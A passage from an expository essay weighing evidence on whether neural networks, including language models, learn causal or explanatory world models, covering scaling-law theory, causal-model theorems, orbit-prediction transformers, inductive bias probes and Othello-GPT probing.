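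When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such sentences, the loss fell in steps near the predicted amounts of data. They then examined the representations in convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, whose layers matched the levels of the tree. In networks trained on few sentences, swapping one synonym for another changed the representation about as much as swapping the hidden symbol. Past the predicted amount of data, swapping synonyms barely changed the representations in the relevant layers, but swapping the symbol still changed them. The networks had learned to encode the hidden symbol and ignore how it was spelled out. This change came from adding training data while the number of parameters stayed fixed.

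This is latent-variable structure, and the learner learns it from co-occurrence. However, the experimenters had put the hidden symbols into the data, and the convolutional networks had the shape of the tree built in. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that there is no proof that ordinary training follows the grouping procedure.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) later applied part of the theory to real text instead of an artificial grammar, using two measured properties of a text collection. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ). If P is now the number of training tokens, correlations can be distinguished from sampling error up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).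 If a model makes good use of everything within that distance, its avoidable loss should shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. The predicted exponent is 0.185, so training on ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 and the reduction is about 28%. Small transformers trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions, with no parameter adjusted to fit. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, though, because direct counting is infeasible for long contexts. The models also had only enough data to make use of a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models accept more than 100,000.

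All of this is compatible with the view that co-occurrence explains the representations, because the formula depends only on the statistics of the text and would hold whether or not a model encoded a hierarchy. The artificial grammar is better evidence for the second view, since its hidden variables make good prediction possible with far less data. A stricter test of explanatory structure would be to change one rule of the grammar after training and check whether a network could use the new rule while keeping the others.

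### What a robust decision-maker must know

Other defenders argue from performance to structure. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what any decision-maker must know if its decisions stay good when the world changes. They measure decision quality by regret, the amount by which a decision's expected value falls short of the best available. The changes they consider are interventions that fix a variable or transform its value without regard to other variables, and random mixtures of these interventions.

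Their main theorem covers problems where decisions do not affect the environment and no single choice is always best. For almost all such problems, the optimal decisions under every intervention determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the outcome, including the direction and probabilities of each dependency. Decisions with small regret determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak dependencies.

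A version of the barometer example with only the pressure and the storm shows how the proof works. A sailor must choose whether to sail. Sailing is worth 1 in calm weather and −1 in a storm, and staying ashore is worth 0. The sailor cannot observe the weather but knows about any intervention.

Suppose someone forces the pressure down, which makes the chance of a storm 0.7. Sailing is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the sailor should stay ashore. Now suppose a lottery picks the intervention, forcing the pressure down with probability q and otherwise forcing the weather to be calm. Sailing is then worth −0.4q + (1 − q), or 1 − 1.4q, so a good sailor sails when q is below about 0.714 and stays ashore when it is above that.

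An observer who knows what each outcome is worth but nothing about weather can work backwards from that switch. If p is the unknown chance of a storm under forced low pressure, the switch comes at q = 1/(2p), so p must be 0.7. A similar lottery with the pressure forced to normal gives a chance of 0.05, and one that leaves the pressure alone gives 0.18. The first two figures differ, so the pressure affects the storm. The third can be 0.18 only if the pressure is low with probability 0.2. The observer has recovered the direction of the dependency and all its probabilities from the sailor's choices alone. If the storm affected the pressure instead, forcing the pressure would leave the chance of a storm at 0.18, and a good sailor would switch at different points.

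The sailor may use rules of thumb, but rules that work in every lottery must contain the same information as the causal model. The theorem therefore implies that no stock of heuristics, however large, gives full robustness without causal knowledge. It does not specify how a network stores that information. Its premise is also close to the definition of explanatory structure, which already requires right answers after a dependency changes. Only experiments can determine whether a particular language model satisfies the premise.

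### Many goals instead of many worlds

A second theorem keeps the world fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

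√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

The proof again relies on a switch between two options. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.3. The agent will take the action ten times and can aim to reach that state either at most r times or more than r times. The better choice changes when r reaches 3, the median number of successes, so the value of r at the switch gives an estimate of about 0.3 for the probability. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate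 on average.

The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Roughly, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is.

### Whether a text predictor meets the conditions

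Next-token prediction looks like a sequence of immediate goals, which would put language models in the exempt class. The comparison is imperfect because a language model produces probabilities, not just a preferred choice. Those probabilities are a transition model, but only of how text continues. The network cannot observe the weather behind a weather report, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. They also note that even in a fully visible environment, the transition probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. An agent could therefore handle every goal without encoding that pressure moves the barometer.

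The 2024 theorem is a better fit because it covers prediction tasks and allows some variables to be hidden. Its doubtful premise is that the model has low regret under interventions. Text describes many interventions, and a prompt can specify which one has taken place, much as the sailor hears about the lottery. But training on text rewards accuracy on passages in proportion to how often they occur, so it guarantees little about rare or novel interventions. Richens and Everitt themselves point out that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data do not identify that model.

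Another problem is that the theorem concerns the causes of the predicted outcome, which for a language model is the next word. The most direct causes of a word are the writer's beliefs and purposes. A perfectly robust predictor of weather diaries would therefore have to model the diarists, and it would have to model the weather only to the extent that the weather changed what they wrote. Where a common error determined what they wrote, the predictor would have to reproduce that error.

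Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning on interactive tasks, in which a model might run a program, read the result and try again. This comes closer to the theorems' conditions, because the model's actions change what happens next and a task can take many steps. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) treats such actions as interventions on the world and drops the earlier theorems' unrealistic assumption that the agent is told which environment or goal it faces. The agent has to work out its environment from experience. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must keep something in memory that distinguishes them. For example, the same error message may need different repairs under two versions of a software library, so a programming agent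 has to remember something about the version.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that, under a stronger condition, one can decode the local effects of actions from the agent's memory. The condition is that the memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of test goals. A language model's memory would include the transcript so far and the activations it computes from that transcript.

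Interactive training therefore makes the theorems more relevant, within limits. A language model's success at repairing software is evidence of what it encodes about software, but not about medicine. The theorems also do not involve the number of parameters, so a larger network falls under them only if its size lowers its regret or widens the range of tasks it can perform. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses the model to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look for planning features inside the network.

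### Grades of understanding and implicit explanations

This view is appealing partly because of the idea that understanding means seeing connections. Beckmann and Queloz use this idea to distinguish three grades of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding is a feature that unites many descriptions of one thing, like the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding links such features into facts and sometimes tracks a changing situation. Their example of such tracking is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, whose activations encode the discs' current positions. Principled understanding replaces a list of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, as the rule for clock-face addition would.

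The first two grades need only latent-variable structure, whereas principled understanding comes close to explanatory structure. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking as evidence that training for prediction can produce advanced mechanisms. In grokking, a small network first memorises its examples, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly after much more training. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced the memorised examples with a rule. The length of training varies in this case, while the number of parameters and the data stay the same.

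Beckmann and Queloz do not think the higher grades displace the lower ones. Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its encoding of the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simple rules take less computation when few squares remain. Training reduces the loss by any available means, so a better predictor may contain both more principles and more shortcuts. This weakens the claim that better prediction *requires* explanatory structure, which may be true of only some parts of a task.

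Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They reason that natural laws produce regularities in the world, and that these regularities carry over into training data. For instance, an equation and a starting position are enough to calculate every later position of an ideal pendulum. They conclude that a network that handles new cases well must have captured some of this structure, and that the way it computes its answers is therefore an explanation.

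However, the explanation is of the network's own behaviour, as with the network that recognised horses by a watermark. Treating it as an explanation of the world requires assuming that the network succeeds on new cases because it has found the true dependencies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or use collections of faulty heuristics, and researchers have trained models that predict orbits well without encoding the law of gravity. Compression does not guarantee explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

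### New mathematical results

Recent evidence for this view comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

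The model cannot have recited this result, because no earlier text contained it. Earlier text would, if anything, have led a model towards the opposite answer, since it presented Erdős's statement as a conjecture, not an error. A proof also has to be correct at every step, and a long sequence of steps that merely resembled those in other proofs would almost certainly contain an error. Whatever produced the disproof kept track of which statements follow from which, at least well enough to produce and select a valid argument.

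That requirement applies to the whole process and doesn't determine what the network represents. The network may encode the relevant dependencies and derive the result from them. It may instead recombine known techniques in many ways, with checks along the way to remove the failures, so that the selection supplies much of the reliability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model, which gives probabilities for the next token, from a system built around it, which may draw many samples or use tools. A proof is the output of a system. It is also a single success, whereas the theorems about agents require good performance across a family of tasks.

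One could learn more by varying the problem. For example, the distance between two points could be defined as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between them. With 50 points on the left side of a unit square and 50 on the right, every point on one side is exactly one unit from every point on the other, which gives at least 2,500 pairs. The count grows with the square of the number of points, far faster than Erdős conjectured for ordinary distance. A model that encodes how the count depends on the definition of distance should be able to work this out and handle definitions that no textbook discusses. Reliable answers across many such changes would be better evidence of explanatory structure than one proof, however difficult. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model's activations to find out how it represents the definition, which outsiders cannot do with an unreleased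 model.

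## The view that architecture and data decide, and size does not

A network can predict its training data almost perfectly in more than one way, and only some of these ways encode what depends on what. According to the third view, the network's architecture, data and training task determine which way it finds. If so, adding parameters would make its predictions more accurate without changing the kind of structure behind them.

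The history of astronomy provides a test case. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force, F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers cases that the ellipses do not, such as a comet passing close to Jupiter. A network trained only on planets' positions could learn only something like Kepler's ellipses, or it could also learn something like Newton's law.

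### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million artificial solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, and the network received a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. The researchers turned positions into tokens by rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

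The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out what the predictions were based on. It tests how a network generalizes from a few examples, and does not read a variable from the network's activations, as its name might suggest. A few examples never settle how to treat new cases, so a learner has to rely on its own tendencies. A physicist who saw a handful of values of an unknown quantity would look for a function of masses, positions and velocities, and a network that has learned the same physics should do the same. The experimenter therefore creates many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system. A fresh copy of the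 network is fine-tuned on each data set, meaning that its training continues on the new task. The experimenter then checks which inputs the copies treat alike.

A walker on a line with three positions makes a small example. The walker starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. Each small data set gives every position a 0 or a 1 at random. Suppose one learner goes by the walker's position and another goes only by the last move, with unrelated answers for "right" and "left". Across many data sets, their answers agree this often:

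| Pair of move sequences | Same position? | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" and "right, right, left" | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| "right, right" and "right, stay, right" | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| "right" and "right, right" | No | 50% | 100% |
| "right" and "right, stay, right" | No | 50% | 100% |
| "right, right, left" and "right, right" | No | 50% | 50% |
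| "right, right, left" and "right, stay, right" | No | 50% | 50% |

The probe yields two scores. R-IB measures whether a learner respects states, giving the same answer for the same state. It runs from 0 at 50% agreement to 1 at full agreement, so the last-move learner, which averages 75% on the first two pairs, scores 0.5. D-IB measures whether a learner distinguishes states. Its scale is reversed, with full agreement at 0 and the chance level of 50% at 1, and the last-move learner again scores 0.5. Both scores are necessary because a learner that always gave the same answer would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that guessed at random would score 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

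Orbits have a continuous range of states, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a simple model given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly. They used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so a network might do poorly because it cannot infer that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues anticipated a similar problem and trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. That network still did poorly, even though they gave it two known answers for every test orbit so that it could work out anything constant.

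### Five force laws

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the original network to predict force itself. With 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system as examples, its predictions of the remaining forces were poor. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes in about 10,000 two-body systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's predictions and obtained five formulas:

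| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The method itself can find the right law, since it recovered Newton's formula all five times from an oracle that based each prediction on the two most similar known states.

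Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas may not support so strong a conclusion. All five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no simple formula, the search returns whatever happens to fit each sample. It is safer to conclude that the predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five different laws.

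### Boards that allow the same moves

In the orbit experiment everyone used one design of network. For two simpler domains, Vafa and colleagues compared five designs: the transformer, two older recurrent networks (the RNN and the LSTM), which carry a running summary through the sequence, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also carries such a summary. One domain was the walker on a line, now with up to five positions. The other was Othello, where the network sees only the list of moves and the state is the board. The table gives R-IB and D-IB for networks that started from random weights, followed by the scores of networks that had first learned to predict moves:

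| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

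On the line with five positions, every trained network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer had the lowest scores of the five networks. All five were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from the architecture. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the claim that architecture matters.

In Othello, the networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time, but training on moves lowered D-IB for every design, meaning that the networks became more likely to treat different boards as the same. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards that allow the same next moves, because predicting the next token requires no finer distinction. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and the other four designs showed the same pattern.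 When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had pieces of the wrong colour but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traced this pattern to three influences on the weights during training. First, encoding a square that affects the next legal move reduces the error on the next token. Second, a square that does not affect that move may matter several moves later, and training also adjusts how the network processes the current token to reduce the error on later ones. Third, the network uses the same weights at every point in the game, so a skill learned at one point carries over to the rest. The paper estimated these influences separately and found that all three promoted the encoding of squares that matter now,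 but only the second and third promoted the encoding of squares that do not matter yet. Transformers therefore encode those squares too, but less reliably, because the first influence does not help.

Some of Vafa and colleagues' results point the same way. They fine-tuned networks to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, which depends on every square. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that started from random weights. The trained network evidently held much information about the board, even though 100 examples were too few to make it rely on that information. The inductive bias probe measures what a network tends to do with little data. A low score is evidence against explanatory structure, which has to be available for reuse in a new task, but the network may still hold the information.

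### A poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to find a force law to how it received its data. Gravity depends on distance, so a network needs information about which positions are close together. Rounding coordinates to 7,000 tokens discards this information. The tokens for neighbouring values start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from the orbits which values are neighbours.

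Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token embeddings of the network that Vafa and colleagues released, and recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. The map was broadly right but scrambled in detail, with points on a circle ending up in four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant.

To see what improves such a map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which require only one coordinate. The unexplained share of the variation followed the formula

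1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins for the coordinate and D is the number of training tokens. With 100,000 tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.999 for 128 bins and 0.991 for 1,024. Anyone who doubles the number of bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Wider embeddings helped much less. The map stopped improving once the embedding had about eight dimensions. With 7,000 bins, as in the original experiment, 768 dimensions were no better than 32 and may have been slightly worse. This is direct evidence that one kind of size does not help, but it concerns only embedding width and a very simple property, the order of points along a line. More data helped, although the gains slowed at the largest amounts.

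Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network takes its own predictions as input when it forecasts many steps ahead, so small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

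### Two steps of context or a hundred

A good map was still not enough to produce Newton's law. A transformer normally uses everything earlier in its input, whereas Newton's law needs only the two latest positions. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is the time step, and M is the mass of the sun, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. For example, in a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, suppose the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals.

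Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers that took different numbers of past positions as input, and used linear probes to look for two sets of variables in their activations. One set described the force, and the other described the ellipse by its two axes and a vector giving its orientation and elongation.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Forecast error |
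|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

At lengths in between, the force became steadily harder to read as the length increased, and the ellipse became easier. The network with 100 positions predicted better, probably because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them than a calculation from two points is. The network with the lower error therefore had the less explanatory encoding, which counts against at least the simplest form of the view that better prediction requires explanatory structure.

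A short summary published with *From Kepler to Newton* states the third view, that the key is "not providing more data or larger models" but a few simple assumptions about the physical world. The claim about data fits poorly with the formula for the spatial map. In their experiments on force, Liu and colleagues varied the context length but not the number of parameters, so those experiments do not test the claim about larger models. They also relied on probes, which cannot establish that a network uses the force it encodes. GM was always 1 in their data, so the force depended only on the current position. Any network that kept the position therefore already contained the force in some form, and the probe measured how easy it was to read.

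### Whether the ellipse is a wrong answer

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, that a network with an ellipse has a perfectly good world model. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several models of the world may fit the same observations.

The mathematics supports this for a single planet. When the sun's mass is fixed, the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel, and those three determine the position and velocity. Either description determines every future position, so no record of such orbits could be evidence for one over the other, just as no record of the weather could distinguish between the three arrangements of pressure, barometer and storm.

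A fitted ellipse and the force law give different predictions when conditions change. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was on a circular orbit. The planet would escape and never return, but an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would still predict a circular orbit. The force law would predict the escape with the sun's mass M halved and the rest of the calculation unchanged. If a second planet were added, the two planets would pull on each other and neither would follow a fixed ellipse. The force law would still apply, with one more term in the force for each new body. Liu makes the same point about chaotic motion, where the geometric approach fails, and suggests training on more varied tasks as one remedy.

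No such case occurred in the training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, so a network that had learned to continue ellipses would have made no errors for training to correct. Their results therefore show that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning a force law. A network trained on data that required such a law might still learn it. Liu and colleagues did calculate their orbits from gravity, but they used only one planet and one mass for the sun, so it is unknown whether even their two-position network could handle a sun of half the mass.

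Two follow-ups from late 2026 come closer to testing such changes. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports that models without built-in physics often went wrong over long forecasts and failed when a physical parameter changed. Adding general constraints, such as a separate channel for energy loss, largely solved both problems, and the models could then learn the specific laws from data.

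In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied planetary orbits again, using a transformer the same size as Vafa and colleagues' network. They also trained it to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This extra task reduced the squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, averaged over five training runs. Some of the benefit came from extra information, because the angular momentum labels depend on masses and velocities that the network didn't otherwise receive. When both versions received these as input, the error was 0.23 without the extra task and 0.14 with it, and the task helped in only three of the five runs.

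Christou and colleagues also tested how well networks learned the direction of the force from 25 examples per orbit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary network scored 0.34 and the best variant 0.54. That variant predicted movements relative to the star and had the additional task of predicting how its own representation of each body would change. When the star's mass doubled, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These figures come from a single training run, and a network that scores 0.54 is still far from having learned a force law. Another variant made the most accurate forecasts but conserved angular momentum less well than the version it was based on, so better prediction again did not bring better physics. The systems with several planets were still independent orbits superimposed on one another, so the study did not test three interacting bodies.

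### Changing the task instead of the size

Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared small and large networks on the force problem. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) compared them in artificial worlds where actions lead from one numbered state to another. In one world, "left" and "right" are opposites, so a network that has seen "left" lead from state 2 to state 1 should be able to work out that "right" leads from 1 to 2, even if it has never seen that step.

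Detkov and Thomson trained transformers to predict each next state on a path. The transformers learned every step they had seen but almost none of the steps missing from their training data. Accuracy on the missing steps stayed at chance when Detkov and Thomson increased the number of parameters from 0.33 million to 5.6 million, then the number of states from 1,024 to 8,192, and then the length of training from 15,000 to 300,000 steps. They then trained the largest network on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden, so it had to predict where "left, left" would lead without seeing the stop in between, and its accuracy on the missing steps was 97%.

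They explain the difference with a simple linear model, in which each state s is a vector xₛ and each action is a matrix. To predict the result of two actions, the network applies the second matrix to the output of the first. This works best if the output of "left" from state 2 is the same vector that represents state 1 as a starting point. Then going left and right returns every state seen in training to its own vector, and with enough such states the "right" matrix must be the inverse of the "left" matrix. The "right" matrix therefore gives the correct answer even for steps that were not in the training data. If the intermediate state is visible, the network can learn each step as a separate fact, so training does not push the vectors to match.

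Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary next-token training does not inherently encourage a transformer to compress what it has read into a compact state with consistent rules. They add a training task in which the model predicts its own next internal state.

Detkov and Thomson's result supports the claim that size does not decide the outcome, but only across a 17-fold range of sizes, all far below that of any useful language model. It also complicates the claim about architecture. Attention, recurrent and state-space networks all failed with the ordinary task and mostly succeeded with the other one, so in these worlds the training task mattered more than the architecture. Even with the better task, accuracy in another world fell from 95% when a missing step followed directly from familiar ones to 49% when it depended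 on another missing step, and to 15% when it depended on a chain of two.

### From simulators to text

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a reason to think this might also apply to a model trained on all kinds of text, though that is not obvious. They studied agents that learn to control simple physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, and found that several earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. They argue that if a model cannot learn accurate dynamics in such a simple setting, we can hardly expect it to in a complex one.

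The argument is weaker for text. In a narrow simulator, a shortcut can be good enough because nothing in the data requires more. Text contains Newton's law, along with worked problems about comets, tides and satellites. A language model also has to use the same physics in many kinds of passage, which is the variety Liu recommends.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet around a sun and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, labelled only as the "outcome", and asked for the outcomes at the rest. In one example, the outcome was 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01). Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could calculate from this value alone that the outcome should be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at (−20.28, −15.66). Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression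 did not recover Newton's law from them.

All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied, which is a failure of reuse. However, the test covered only five solar systems and did not examine the models' representations. Newer models may do better. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa commented that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

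In a more controlled test, Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned language models on facts about renamed people. The models had to learn, for example, that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and apply this to people whose grandparents the text never mentioned. One version of the text named the person in between, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". With models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of realistic articles, accuracy on the missing facts was 0% for the first version and 81% for the second. Accuracy therefore depended on the wording, and billions of parameters did not make up for the first version's wording.

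The second wording nearly states the answer, because a model only has to learn that "parent's parent" and "grandparent" mean the same. When Detkov and Thomson removed this kind of shortcut from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, and the models still failed the ordinary task completely. The models also had to recall the facts from training, which is harder than reasoning from facts in the prompt. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees family relations in both wordings across a vast number of documents, and the experiment does not show how much a larger model could learn from that mixture.

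## Whether a variable that can be read is a variable the model uses

The three views disagree about what language models encode, and much of the evidence comes from probes. A probe can succeed even if the model's answers do not depend on the variable the probe reads. Researchers therefore use controls to test whether the information comes from the model, and activation interventions to test whether the model uses it.

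### Controls for probes

A probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the model's activations. The labels have no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, such as parts of speech, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also train the probe on a network with random weights for comparison, since such a network preserves some information about its input but has learned nothing.

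A high score is also less impressive if most of it was available without the computation of interest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore gives each probe's score a floor and a ceiling. If one can get 75% of the answers right without the computation, a probe that gets 90% right has covered only 60% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score.

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that a model uses the variable the probe reads. In language models, the activations for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" partly mirror the similarities between the colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such matches are easy to find. A match may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else, in this case perhaps the way people use colour words. Like Yetman, Williams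 counts the colour match as a representation of colour only if the model uses it.

### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known test of whether a model uses a variable that can be read from it. The paper trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network receives each move only as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about the board or the rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour.

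After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right at most 80% of the time, little better than the 73% they achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, reached 98% on the trained network and only 75% on the untrained one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. The poor result on the untrained network makes this less likely, but the probe could still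 have combined partial results from the trained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. Its linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. Colour is harder to read because it is the product of two variables. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the second is +1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and a linear probe cannot multiply two of its inputs. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong form.

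For Othello, *How High Is 0.6?* uses as its baseline the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped, which can be worked out just from who played where. Any accuracy above this baseline must come from information about flipped discs. The case for a world model was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

### Changing the board

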